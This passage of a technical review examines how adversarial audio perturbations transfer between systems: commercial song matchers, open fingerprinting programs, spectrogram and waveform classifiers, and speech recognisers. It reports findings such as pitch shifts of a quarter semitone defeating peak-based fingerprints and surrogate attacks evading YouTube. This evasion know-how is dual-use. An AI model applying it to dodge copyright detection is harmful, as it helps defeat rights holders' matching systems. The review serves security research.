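The baseline also does not show why the attack beats noise. White noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, including many where the song has no peaks, while a computed perturbation puts its energy near the peaks. This difference alone may account for much of the factor of three or four, whatever the objective. Neither version includes a stricter control, such as keeping the perturbation's spectrum but scrambling its phases, or adding the perturbation for one song to another.

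Neither version tests the overlap loss on the services either. On the surrogate, that loss removed 95% of the fingerprint with a maximum change of 0.023 and 99% with 0.038. A maximum change of 0.03, between those two values, fooled AudioTag. If AudioTag resembles the surrogate, the simpler overlap loss might have fooled it with the same maximum change. The tests therefore show that perturbations from a peak-based surrogate can transfer to commercial matchers, but not that the robust loss was the reason.

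It is also unclear how much the commercial systems differed from the model used to create the attack. Saadatpanah and colleagues called the transfer surprising because they thought commercial systems probably used trained neural networks rather than hand-designed peaks. They could not check this, and both services may have changed their matchers since.

### A second test on YouTube

In a study published in 2022, Duan and colleagues tested YouTube again with a different kind of perturbation. Their program adds quiet extra instruments that play the song's own notes. A new instrument has different harmonics, so it adds energy at new places in the spectrogram while leaving the melody and rhythm mostly unchanged. Without using gradients, the program searches for the relative instrument volumes that sound best to listeners and still fool a surrogate.

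Unlike the 2020 surrogate, this one joins peaks into pairs and compares hashes, as Shazam's method does. For each genre, the researchers also uploaded altered versions of a song clip to YouTube and set the surrogate's threshold to match the results. The attack is therefore not a pure case of transfer, because they used the target to calibrate the surrogate, though not to shape any particular perturbation.

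To estimate how a perturbation sounds, they had 35 people rate the difference between original and altered versions of 60 clips, from 0 (perfect) to 5 (very noisy). They then trained a model to predict the ratings from changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. The usual measures of perturbation size correlated poorly with the ratings on the same clips. The rank correlation was 0.39 for the $\ell_2$ norm, 0.09 for the largest sample change and 0.01 for SNR, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order.

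The clips mixed white noise, coloured noise and added notes, so the low correlations mostly show that budgets can't be used to compare how different kinds of sound affect listeners. Within one kind, a larger budget presumably still sounds worse. But the fourfold advantage over noise on AudioTag compares different kinds, so it doesn't imply any particular advantage in how the audio sounds.

The main experiment used 240 clips of 30 seconds for each method, including the robust-loss attack, for which Duan and colleagues ran the original code. Every clip fooled the surrogate before it went to a private YouTube channel. The table gives the average predicted rating at two rates of evasion:

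| Method | Rating at 20% evasion | Rating at 80% evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruments | 1.64 | 2.53 |
| Robust loss with a model of hearing | 2.30 | 3.60 |
| Robust loss | 2.70 | nearly 4 |

Random noise did worst, with a rating of almost 5 at 80% evasion. The 2020 attack still worked on YouTube in this later test, but it had to be very noisy to work most of the time. All the clips fooled the surrogate, but at the low-noise end only a fifth fooled YouTube, so success on the surrogate was a weak predictor of success on YouTube.

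A smaller experiment comes close to the missing control. Duan and colleagues also made perturbations at random, with no surrogate or search, and adjusted them to fixed predicted ratings. With 64 clips for each entry, these shares evaded YouTube:

| Random change | Rating 1.5 | Rating 2.5 | Rating 3.5 | Rating 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 9% | 20% | 30% | 39% |
| Rhythm | 8% | 16% | 28% | 55% |
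| Timbre (one extra instrument) | 14% | 31% | 48% | 70% |

Adding one randomly chosen instrument evaded YouTube 31% of the time at a rating of 2.5, while the robust-loss attack reached 20% at a slightly worse rating of 2.7. With noisier perturbations, the robust-loss attack did better, reaching 80% at a rating of nearly 4, compared with 70% at 4.5 for the random instrument. The two experiments used different clips, and the 31% figure has a margin of about 11 points either way, so the first comparison is close to a tie. Even so, it suggests that for quiet perturbations, the kind of sound an attacker adds matters at least as much as optimising it on a surrogate.

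Later attacks on music have also moved away from adding noise. *MAIA* (2025) uses a generative model to fill in selected passages of a recording so that the result misleads a classifier. The black-box version, with up to 1,000 queries, succeeded 80.1% of the time against cover-song identification and 77.9% against genre classification. These figures are weak evidence of transfer between song-matching systems, because the attack learns from the target's responses and neither task is fingerprinting.

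### A gradient attack on CLAP

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues used open matchers, so the researchers know exactly what each one computes, but they did not design the attack to transfer. They used projected gradient descent to push a track's CLAP embedding away from its original position, then gave the altered audio to the other matchers. The benchmark was meant to find out which watermarks and fingerprints can reconnect a file with a lost record of its origin, and security was one part of it.

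The audio index held 6,350 recordings, of which 1,000 were registered and the rest were there as distractors. A match counted only if its score passed a strict threshold, one that about one in a million comparisons with wrong recordings would pass. The researchers also looked for the smallest change of pitch or tempo that broke each match:

| Program | Matches lost, 20 dB target | Matches lost, 40 dB target | Median pitch change that broke the match | Median tempo change |
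|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 100% | 100% | 2 semitones | 10% |
| ISCC Audio-Code | 27% | 3% | 0.25 semitones | 2% |
| audfprint | 12% | 0% | 0.25 semitones | 2% |
| Chromaprint | 0% | 0% | 0.25 semitones | 5% |

The perturbations were somewhat quieter than targeted. For the 40 dB target, the median was 43 dB, which means the perturbation's rms level was 0.7% of the recording's.

At 20 dB, the ISCC Audio-Code lost about 16 of the 60 tracks and audfprint lost about 7. Chromaprint lost none, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

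The losses nearly disappear at 40 dB, which fits Kazempourradi and colleagues' explanation that the added signal acts as ordinary noise but would also fit a weak form of transfer. The benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include random noise of equal power judged by the same rule. Moderate noise hardly affected how often any of the programs ranked the right track first, but that is an easier test than clearing the threshold.

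Two matchers can use identical features and still differ greatly in how much disturbance they tolerate. The ISCC Audio-Code is built from Chromaprint, which keeps a long series of numbers and can align any part of a query with the stored track. The ISCC code compresses the whole series into a single code of 64 or 256 bits. In the ordinary tests, Chromaprint found the right track from a five-second excerpt every time, while the ISCC code found it 10% of the time.

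### Why a small pitch shift works

The programs that resisted the gradient attack all failed when the pitch was raised by a quarter of a semitone, which increases every frequency by about 1.5%. This was the smallest change the researchers tried, so an even smaller one might have been enough.

On audfprint's grid, with bins 21.5 Hz wide, that moves a peak at 1,000 Hz by two-thirds of a bin and one at 3,000 Hz by two bins. Most peaks above 1,000 Hz therefore change bins, and their hashes no longer match because audfprint looks up exact hashes. A tempo change alters the timing instead. A query that runs 2% fast moves ahead of the original by one of audfprint's 23-millisecond steps about every 1.2 seconds. Hashes from different parts of the clip then point to different offsets, and too few agree on any one offset to produce a match.

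Chromaprint's bands are wider, one for each note of the scale. A quarter-semitone shift moves part of each note's energy into the next band, which is enough to change many of the stored bits. At two semitones, Chromaprint ranked the right track first only 1% of the time and audfprint 7%, while CLAP did so 91% of the time. CLAP describes what kind of music a track is, and raising a song by two semitones doesn't change that.

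A pitch shift is a small change only by some measures. The difference between the shifted song and the original soon has about twice the song's power, as it does for a delayed copy, so a limit on sample changes or on SNR would rule the shift out. Both the pitch shift and the peak-moving attack work by moving peaks, but the peak-moving attack must keep its changes to the waveform within a limit. Listeners don't compare samples or power, so a real evader has no reason to respect that limit. A matching system that resists only small additive perturbations may still be vulnerable to pitch shifting, which is easier.

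### Distance between surrogate and target

Together, the two studies suggest that a perturbation transfers when the target relies on the same features as the surrogate. Perturbations made with a peak-based surrogate transferred to commercial song matchers, but those made with an embedding of musical content did not transfer to programs that match peaks or bands.

The rule is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the studies also differ in loudness and objective. By the estimate above, the attack on AudioTag ran at about 16 dB and the one on Content ID at about 5 dB, while the loudest attack in the benchmark had a target of 20 dB. At 5 dB, the perturbations for CLAP might well have broken more of the matches simply as noise. The robust loss is also designed for transfer, unlike the attack on CLAP.

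But loudness can't explain everything. By the same estimate, Saadatpanah and colleagues removed 90% of their own surrogate's fingerprint at about 30 dB. The perturbations for CLAP at 20 dB had ten times that power, relative to the music, and audfprint still matched 88% of the tracks. The two matchers have different grids and thresholds, so the comparison only suggests that audfprint kept matching mostly because of the perturbation's direction. A perturbation that follows CLAP's gradient moves the embedding but doesn't have to move any peaks.

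Stronger evidence comes from the image half of the benchmark, where Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked some of the same matchers both directly and by transfer. For the transfer attack they computed perturbations on three neural networks at once, one from each of the families DINOv2, SSCD and OpenCLIP. The budget was 8 grey levels, meaning that no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. These are the rates of evasion on 100 images:

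| Image matcher | Direct attack | Transferred attack, 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (one of the three surrogates) | 100% at 2 grey levels | evaded |
| ISC21 winner (a network trained to detect copies) | 100% at 2 grey levels | 10% |
| PDQ (a hash of coarse brightness patterns) | 97% at 8 grey levels | 0% |

PDQ failed almost every time when the attacker worked on PDQ itself, and never when the attacker worked on the three networks with the same budget. The ISC21 winner gave way completely to a direct attack with a quarter of the budget. Neither matcher is robust in itself. They survived the transferred attack because the perturbation had been fitted to something else. (The transferred attack had to get below a slightly looser match threshold, which makes evasion a little harder, but that can hardly account for gaps of this size.)

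Only 10% of the perturbations worked on the ISC21 winner, even though it is a neural network like the surrogates and has the same purpose and training images as SSCD. Being the same broad type of system is evidently not enough for attacks to transfer. Closely related models do seem to share weaknesses, since every version of DINOv2 failed, including the larger one that was not among the surrogates.

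An attack can also appear to transfer between systems that have no features in common if the target contains a step that small changes can disrupt. The ISCC Image-Code missed 54% of the images after the transferred attack at only 2 grey levels. The researchers traced this to a step that trims uniform borders from a picture. A faint disturbance of a white background switches the trimming on or off, so the code describes a differently cropped image. Any faint perturbation might have had the same effect.

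For audio, the benchmark includes no corresponding gradient attacks on Chromaprint or audfprint themselves, so it is unclear how much of their resistance comes from their distance from the attacked model and how much from a robust design. The earlier success against a peak-based surrogate suggests that audfprint, at least, would do much worse against an attack computed on its own peaks. Kazempourradi and colleagues also caution that their samples were small and their attacks simple. A stronger attack on CLAP, or one computed on several matchers together, could transfer better.

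### What neural fingerprints are trained to withstand

Neural fingerprints are a possible replacement for matchers that a slight change of pitch can defeat, but which distortions they withstand depends heavily on the ones their designers include in training.

Araz and colleagues trained NMFP to recognise songs recorded by microphone in noisy places. The training copies contain background noise from 15 kinds of everyday scene, echoes measured in real rooms and the colouring that real microphones add. When the researchers replaced an earlier system's noises and echoes with more varied ones and changed nothing else, the hit rate for one-second clips from real venues rose from 33.6% to 39.4%. In a later step, letting the echoes last for up to a second instead of cutting them off after 75 milliseconds added almost four percentage points.

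NMFP showed the same pattern in the 2026 benchmark. It identified every track after a simulated re-recording, and 91% of tracks when other music was mixed in at the same volume. It identified 6% after a pitch shift of two semitones, a distortion it was not trained on.

Singh and colleagues, mostly at the company SoundPatrol, trained networks to recognize tracks despite deliberate edits of the kind found on TikTok. They trained on copies that were played at 0.7 to 1.5 times the original speed, shifted up or down by as much as five semitones, or altered with noise, reverberation, distinct echoes, removal of frequency bands, or compression by Encodec, a neural audio codec. Their best network, built on the music model MuQ, identified 96% of the tracks after a change of speed and 96% after Encodec compression. Dejavu, which matches spectrogram peaks, identified 25% and 3%, respectively.

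Training on a distortion didn't always make a network robust to it. The MuQ network identified only 63% of the tracks when a filter kept just the band from 300 to 1,800 Hz, although its training had included that filter.

The pitch results from the same tests are hard to interpret. The MuQ network scored 94%, but Dejavu, which is untrained and compares the frequencies of peaks, scored 91%. Audfprint works on the same principle and scored only 7% in the benchmark after a shift of two semitones. Perhaps the shifts in the test were much smaller than the stated range. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 94% is weak evidence that training has solved the problem of pitch shifts.

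Neither group tested adversarial perturbations. Araz and colleagues report only natural degradation, real or simulated, and Singh and colleagues leave deliberate changes to evade detection for future work. The benchmark also gives no figure for how the perturbations computed on CLAP affected NMFP.

The image results suggest how a direct attack might turn out. The networks trained to recognise edited copies handled ordinary edits best, and the ISC21 winner led by detecting 75.5% of altered images at a strict threshold. Gradient attacks still defeated all of them at the smallest budget. These networks were also the easiest to trick into false matches. With a budget of 4 grey levels, Kazempourradi and colleagues made the ISC21 winner match 87% of unrelated images to a chosen registered image, while PDQ accepted only 6% of such forgeries even at 16. They suggest that training for robustness makes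 the similarity score change smoothly as the pixels change, which lets a gradient method follow it. If the same holds for sound, a network that tolerates more ordinary damage could be easier to steer towards a false match, which in copyright matching means a claim against someone who used nothing protected.

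## From spectrogram models to waveform models

Fingerprinting programs reduce a spectrogram to peaks or bands. Many other recognisers feed the whole spectrogram to a convolutional network of the kind designed for photographs, so an attacker can treat it as an image and add the perturbation directly to its cells. Saadatpanah and colleagues instead pass gradients back through the Fourier step of their surrogate and change the waveform. A recogniser in use receives sound, so an attacker who has edited a spectrogram still has to find a sound that produces it, and usually no such sound exists.

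### Grids that no sound produces

When frames overlap, neighbouring columns of a spectrogram are computed from some of the same samples, so their values must be compatible. *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026) uses the word "consistent" for a spectrogram that can be computed from some signal. Most edited spectrograms are inconsistent.

Cutting a recording of three samples, 5, 3 and 1, into two overlapping frames gives (5, 3) and (3, 1). With no fading, the Fourier transform of a two-sample frame is just the sum and difference of its samples, so the spectrogram is 8 and 2 for the first frame and 4 and 2 for the second. Both frames contain the middle sample, which is (8 − 2)/2 = 3 from the first frame and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 from the second.

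Now raise the first cell from 8 to 10. The first frame then calls for samples of 6 and 4, while the second still calls for 3 and 1. The usual inversion averages the two values for the middle sample, so the rebuilt recording is 6, 3.5 and 1. Analysing it again gives 9.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The edit has shrunk in the cell where the attacker made it and has spread to the other three. The table adds two more edits:

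| Edit to the four cells | Rebuilt samples | Edit after a new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| +2, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 3.5, 1 | +1.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| +1, −1, −1, −1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, −1 | 6, 3, 2 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |

The last two edits change every cell by the same magnitude and differ only in the signs of those changes, yet one vanishes and the other survives intact. A network that takes the edited grid directly as input might respond strongly to either.

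Write $P$ for the round trip of rebuilding the audio and analysing it again. If $X$ is the spectrogram of a real recording, including its phases, and $E$ is the edit, then

$$P(X+E)=X+PE$$

The original comes back unchanged, but only $PE$ remains of the edit. For a grid of $T$ frames and $F$ frequencies and a recording of $L$ samples, *Consistent ICA* (2020) shows that the edits that vanish form a space of $TF-L$ dimensions. In the example that is 4 − 3 = 1, so only multiples of the second edit vanish entirely. *Frequency-Undersampled Short-Time Fourier Transform* (2020) reports that real spectrograms contain more than twice as many numbers as the signal, so an edit in a random direction would lose at least half its power on average. An attack's edit isn't random, so it could lose more or less.

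The attacker also needs phases, because image-style networks usually read only magnitudes. The simplest choice is to reuse the phases of the original recording. If those aren't available, the attacker can use the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts from guessed phases, rebuilds the audio, analyses it, keeps the new phases, restores the desired magnitudes and repeats. With an edited spectrogram, the result can contain errors from both inconsistency and bad phases, and *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) notes that the two can't be cleanly separated.

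Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, dealt with this during the attack itself. After each gradient step on the spectrogram, they set negative magnitudes to zero, rebuilt the audio with the original phases and computed a new spectrogram from it. This removed edits that no sound can produce. They attacked genre classifiers directly. On a collection of Latin music, the accuracy of a network that reads one frame at a time fell from 63% to 3%, with perturbations at an average SNR of 37.8 dB. A convolutional network that reads about two seconds at a time still classified 21% correctly, although the perturbations against it were much louder, at 9.6 dB.

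### The genre experiment

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether an edit computed on a spectrogram network would also fool one that takes waveforms as input. They used GTZAN, a set of 1,000 thirty-second music clips in ten genres, and split each clip into overlapping five-second segments. The surrogate was a small spectrogram network with four convolutional layers, and the target waveform network had five.

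They computed two untargeted attacks on the spectrogram. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every cell by the same amount, up or down, in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, as projected gradient descent does. They then rebuilt the audio with the original phases and gave it to the waveform network. These are the accuracies for whole clips:

| | Spectrogram network | Waveform network | SNR of rebuilt audio |
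|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.6% | 78.0% | |
| Rebuilt without an attack | | 78.3% | above 90 dB |
| FGSM | 16.8% | 27.9% | 14.6 dB |
| BIM | 9.9% | 33.4% | 20.2 dB |

The second row is a control that rules out the rebuilding itself as the cause of the errors. It also explains why Koerich and colleagues didn't test attacks on mel spectrograms this way. A mel spectrogram has no usable phases, so they had to rebuild the audio with Griffin-Lim, and even unaltered music reached only 8.7 dB when rebuilt.

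The experiment lacks a test with random noise at the same SNR. Such a test matters because any wrong genre counts as a success, and at 14.6 dB the perturbation has about 3.5% of the music's power. All four people in a small listening test heard a difference, which most of them described as a slight background noise. The order of the two attacks also looks suspicious, because BIM did more damage to the surrogate, but FGSM, whose perturbations had 3.6 times the power, did more damage to the target. Loudness would explain this, but so would overfitting, since an iterative attack fits its surrogate more closely. The results are consistent with both explanations.

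The networks were also more alike than "spectrogram" and "waveform" suggest. The waveform network's first layer is a fixed bank of 32 gammatone filters, which split sound into frequency bands roughly as the ear does, so the network begins by computing something close to a spectrogram. Koerich and colleagues measured the surrogate's errors on the edited spectrograms and not on the rebuilt audio, so we don't know how much of each edit survived the conversion back to audio.

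### Waveform networks that resisted

Transfer was much weaker in other experiments. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019), attacks computed on log-mel networks transferred worst to the one network that takes raw audio as input. The only attacks that fooled it were computed on a network with the same architecture, DenseNet, which suggests that transfer depends on architecture as well as input type.

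Deng, Chen and colleagues altered fake speech recordings so that a detector would accept them as genuine (*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, 2022). They compared networks that read waveforms, spectrograms, MFCCs and LFCCs. MFCCs and LFCCs are condensed forms of the spectrogram that describe the overall shape of the spectrum in each frame with a few dozen numbers. Perturbations computed on any of the three spectrogram-based networks fooled the other two at least 96% of the time but never fooled the waveform network. Perturbations computed on the waveform network fooled the spectrogram network 99% of the time, the LFCC network 64% and the MFCC network 39%.

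Inconsistency can't be the reason here, because Deng and colleagues added their perturbations to the waveform. The difference in goals probably matters more. Ordinary damage can easily cause a song to be classified as the wrong one of ten genres, but it won't necessarily make fake speech look genuine. The perturbations may also have been quieter. Deng and colleagues report SNRs of 34 to 40 dB, but their printed formula would give half the usual number of decibels, so we can't safely compare these figures directly with the genre experiment.

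Deng and colleagues recommend waveform networks as a defence against spectrogram attacks, but their waveform network resisted nearly every attack that was not computed on that exact network. When they cut the altered recordings from 64,600 samples to 48,000 and tried them on a network of the same design built for the shorter length, the success rate fell from 100% to 1%. The zero success rates therefore reflect how narrowly attacks fit this design as much as the gap between spectrograms and waveforms.

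Speech denoisers, which clean up a recording instead of labelling it, show the same pattern. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports almost no transfer of inaudible perturbations from Demucs, a waveform model, to FSN+, a spectrogram model. But the attacks didn't transfer between three versions of Demucs either.

### Spectrogram type and sampling rate

*From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) and the longer *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), by the same researchers, are often relevant to questions about spectrogram settings. Their main tables are identical, so they amount to one set of experiments. The researchers trained image networks on recordings of environmental sounds, such as sirens, drilling and dog barks, and ran six attacks on each network. Most of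 the tests are white-box, meaning that the attacker works directly on the network they are trying to fool.

One part does measure transfer between three networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet) that read the same type of grid. The middle column below shows the average score for direct attacks on ResNet-18. The score approaches 1 as more attacks succeed. A wavelet spectrogram uses short waves stretched to different lengths instead of fixed frames, so its time resolution varies with frequency.

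| Input | Direct attacks | Transfer between networks |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 0.95 | 58% |
| Fourier spectrogram | 0.96 | 62% |
| Wavelet spectrogram | 0.93 | 69% |

Wavelet networks were slightly harder to fool directly, and one of the strongest attacks needed nearly twice as many gradient computations against them. Yet they had the highest rate of transfer, so a representation that makes direct attacks take more computation doesn't necessarily make transferred attacks less likely to work.

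Sampling rate and frame length mattered less. Going from 8,000 to 24,000 samples a second lowered the average score for direct attacks on MFCC networks from 0.96 to 0.93, and Fourier frames of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 samples all gave scores between 0.96 and 0.97. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that more accurate networks are easier to fool. That fits the results for sampling rate fairly well, but not those for grid type, since the wavelet networks were generally the most accurate and the hardest to fool. None of these tests measures transfer from one sampling rate or frame length to another.

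Changing the colours of the spectrogram images had a larger effect than changing the sampling rate. With a different colour scheme, the scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.88, and accuracy also fell. Colour has no counterpart in sound. The attacks changed images, and Esmaeilpour and colleagues never rebuilt audio from them. They write that this would not be technically difficult because a spectrogram and its signal are interchangeable, but that is true only of consistent spectrograms with their phases. The networks took magnitudes as input, and these had also been resized to 128 by 128 pixels.

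Deng and colleagues tested transfer between settings and found that changing them made little difference. Perturbations computed with a 2,048-point Fourier transform worked 94% of the time on a network that used 1,024 points and every time on one that used 3,072. But they kept the window at 1,024 samples and the step at 512 throughout, so the longer transforms only represented the same frames on a finer frequency axis. The networks also took the whole grid as input instead of looking up exact peaks. These two conditions may explain why the result seems to contradict the earlier argument that a small shift on one grid fails on another.

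### Tests on current models

Recent work still uses both approaches. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) perturbs log-mel spectrograms directly in a white-box setting. This can be a reasonable way to train a classifier, but it doesn't show that any sound would have the same effect.

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, perturb the compressed code inside a neural audio codec. The codec's decoder turns the result into a waveform, so every attack is a real sound, and gradients flow back through the mel and Fourier steps. The untargeted attack fooled two spectrogram classifiers, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer on 96.6% of one-second spoken commands and the convolutional network CNN14 on 99.1% of city sounds. They report no SNR or listening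 test, and don't say how often the classifiers fail on unperturbed sound passed through the codec. They call the perturbations "highly transferable" but leave tests of transfer to future work.

Reading waveforms gives no protection against a direct attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compared six fake-speech detectors that read waveforms with six that read spectrograms. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the waveform detectors averaged 0.75 on clean recordings and 0.09 under projected gradient descent. The fast gradient sign method lowered both groups to about 0.35.

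The most recent evidence of transfer from a spectrogram model to waveform models comes from speech recognition. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, adversarial audio computed on Whisper-small, which reads log-mel spectrograms, gave a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on Wav2Vec2 and 40% on HuBERT. The last two read waveforms, so the attack lost some but far from all of its effect when the input type changed. The attack changed speech features computed by another network, WavLM, rather than a spectrogram, and turned them back into audio with a vocoder, a program that generates sound from such features. WavLM is closely related to HuBERT, which may have helped the perturbations transfer.

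## Why attacks that demand exact words rarely transfer

The attack that transferred from Whisper-small to waveform models only had to produce wrong words. Someone hiding a song from a matcher has similar freedom, because the peaks may land anywhere as long as few enough stay in place. A targeted attack on a speech recogniser has no such freedom, because it succeeds only if the target system produces the chosen transcript.

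Many speech recognisers pick a character for each short frame of sound and then merge the results. In a common version, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the recogniser can also output a blank. It merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so "ll-oo-cckk" and "l-o-c-k", where "-" is a blank, both become "lock". An attack that demands "lock" can therefore succeed with different timings, but it fails if a stray "b" at the start changes the result to "block".

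The phrase "open the door" has 13 characters, counting spaces. Suppose each comes out as intended on the target with probability $q$, independently of the others. The whole phrase then transfers with probability

$$q^{13}$$

At $q=0.9$ this is 25%, and at $q=0.5$ it is about one in 8,000. An untargeted attack that corrupted half the characters would almost always succeed. (The sum is only illustrative. Errors tend to cluster, and many recognisers use knowledge of the language to repair some of them.)

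An attack that produces a chosen wrong transcript also counts as an untargeted success, so targeted transfer can't be more common than untargeted transfer for the same perturbations. Nafez and colleagues make the matching point about defences, that a guarantee of the correct transcript would also rule out every chosen replacement. Some replacements are easier than others. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) expect "lock" to be easier to turn into "clock" than into "open".

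### Near-identical recognisers

The same review includes an experiment designed to make transfer as likely as possible. Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser with a recurrent network, on the same recordings with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets random choices in training such as the starting weights. Each copy reached a WER of about 8%.

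The researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and attacked them with the Carlini-Wagner method, which uses gradients to make a target phrase the likely transcript while keeping the perturbation small. They used 11 target phrases, including "open the door" and "turn off all the cameras". For many recordings, they saved both faint perturbations that barely made the surrogate output the target phrase and louder ones that made it do so with high confidence. They counted a transfer only if another copy output the exact target phrase.

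None of the 17,243 samples transferred. The chosen phrase did not even appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

The Carlini-Wagner method tends to stop soon after it fools the surrogate, so the researchers also tried projected gradient descent, which can continue past that point. All 239,968 samples from this attack fooled the surrogate with a confidence above 0.9, but again none transferred.

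These counts overstate the number of independent trials because many samples are successive versions from the same run of the attack. In the first experiment, 98 recordings and 11 phrases make 1,078 combinations. If each combination is one trial, zero successes is compatible with a true transfer rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The scoring also ignored other transcription errors the perturbations caused, so the experiments did not measure untargeted transfer.

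Training the surrogate and target with the same seed made no difference. The paper's text describes nine more models trained this way, but its tables mention one. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the result to the graphics processors used for training, which can round the same calculation slightly differently from run to run. These differences grow until the trained models draw different boundaries between transcripts.

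That explains why the copies differ, but not why the difference would defeat every attack. Attacks often transfer between image classifiers, which train on the same kind of hardware.

Abdullah and colleagues did get some transfer by choosing easier targets. For each recording, they aimed for the transcript that the surrogate ranked second most likely. For "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". The attack transferred for 6.5% of the low-confidence samples and 40% of the high-confidence ones. The rates fell to 3% and 31% when they aimed for the third most likely transcript.

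The gap between the low-confidence and high-confidence samples is consistent with the argument for using a margin in the robust loss. But the high-confidence samples were also louder, and no test used random noise, which might sometimes be enough to make a recogniser switch from its first choice to its second.

### A recogniser small enough to take apart

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find which parts of a recogniser block targeted transfer. They first removed or changed parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, but transfer stayed at 0%, so they could not tell which parts mattered.

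They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, that spells out the spoken digits "one" to "nine" from one-second clips. It computes MFCCs, which summarise each frame's spectrum, and passes them through a network with a simple recurrent layer. They trained five copies with identical settings and seeds. The copies were 95% accurate and agreed with one another 92% of the time.

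The attack turned each digit into each of the others. It penalised large perturbations but set no firm limit on their size, and the researchers kept only samples that the surrogate accepted with a confidence above 0.99. Each copy served in turn as the surrogate, and 42% of the samples made the other copies output the chosen digit. The researchers then changed one part at a time and retrained all five copies:

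| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer | Agreement between copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 92% |
| One label for the whole clip | 99% | |
| Recurrent layer replaced by a convolutional one | 88% | 91% |
| MFCC step replaced by trainable layers | 60% | 94% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% | 87% |
| Images instead of sound | 19% | 92% |
| Sequences of four digits | 4% | 86% |

The largest gain came from no longer spelling the answer. English names for the digits one to nine have four letters on average. If letters transferred independently, a success rate of about 80% per letter would be enough to produce the 42% baseline:

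$$0.805^4\approx0.42$$

With a single label there is only one decision to get right, and nearly every sample transferred.

By the same arithmetic, if each digit transfers 42% of the time, a sequence of four should transfer $0.42^4$, or 3%, of the time. The measured rate was 4%, so requiring several words seems to lower the transfer rate about as much as it would if each word transferred independently.

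The recurrent layer made individual letters less reliable. It carries a running state from frame to frame, so if two copies process an early frame slightly differently, the letters that follow may differ too. The convolutional layer that replaced it uses only nearby frames. Abdullah and colleagues don't test this mechanism, but it would explain why transfer rose to 88% although the recogniser still had to produce text letter by letter.

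A larger vocabulary increases the number of wrong words the target can output. The copies also agreed less often when their vocabulary grew to 30 words, but the researchers argue that a five-point drop in agreement can't account for a 23-point drop in transfer.

Their explanation of the MFCC step's effect is less convincing. They suggest that it smooths the features, which helps the network learn boundaries that resist transfer. As evidence, they report that without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack iterations to 57% after 500, while with MFCCs it stayed level. The fall suggests that long attacks overfit the version without MFCCs, but it doesn't explain why transfer is lower with MFCCs at every stage.

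The result for images came from an unusual test, so it is not good evidence that pictures are harder to attack than sound. The researchers cut pictures of handwritten digits into rows, joined the rows into one long line of numbers and fed it to the speech recogniser as if it were a waveform. Pixels that had been vertical neighbours ended up 128 places apart. In a separate test, an ordinary image classifier with a similar number of weights had a transfer rate of 100%. How the recogniser processes input and produces output therefore seems to matter more than whether the data began as sound or pictures.

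### How far the small model generalises

The five copies in the ablation had the same seed but still disagreed on some clips, so their training, like that of the DeepSpeech models, was not perfectly repeatable. Even so, 99% of samples transferred when the output was a single label. Random variation in training is therefore not enough on its own to prevent targeted transfer, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the output is a long sequence.

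Speaker recognition fits this explanation. These systems identify a voice rather than transcribe words, so a targeted attack does not have to produce an exact sequence. Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted attacks transferred between such systems.

The percentages probably don't carry over to real recognisers. An average English sentence has about 15 words. At 42% per word, a whole sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts, but at 88% per word, the rate for a recogniser without a recurrent layer, it should transfer about 15% of the time. The researchers tested a similar case by training several copies of wav2letter, a full-sized recogniser without a recurrent layer, on about 1,000 hours of speech, and no sample transferred. They attribute the failure to the size of the model and the complexity of its output, both of which the small recogniser was meant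 to exclude.

The small study is thus better evidence for the direction of each factor's effect than for its size in a large system. It changed the factors one at a time, so it can't show whether their effects add up or overlap. It also had only five copies for each condition, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Abdullah and colleagues conclude that real recognisers will probably remain robust to targeted transfer, because they must handle sequences, large vocabularies and long sentences. This conclusion depends on attack methods not changing, since all the samples came from methods that fit one surrogate model and do nothing to help the samples transfer to others.

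### Similar models or sturdier perturbations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that the perturbations in the 2020 experiments were fitted too closely to one DeepSpeech model. They reject the idea that speech recognisers are inherently resistant, and argue that the robustness of the features an attack adds may matter more than how similar the two models are.

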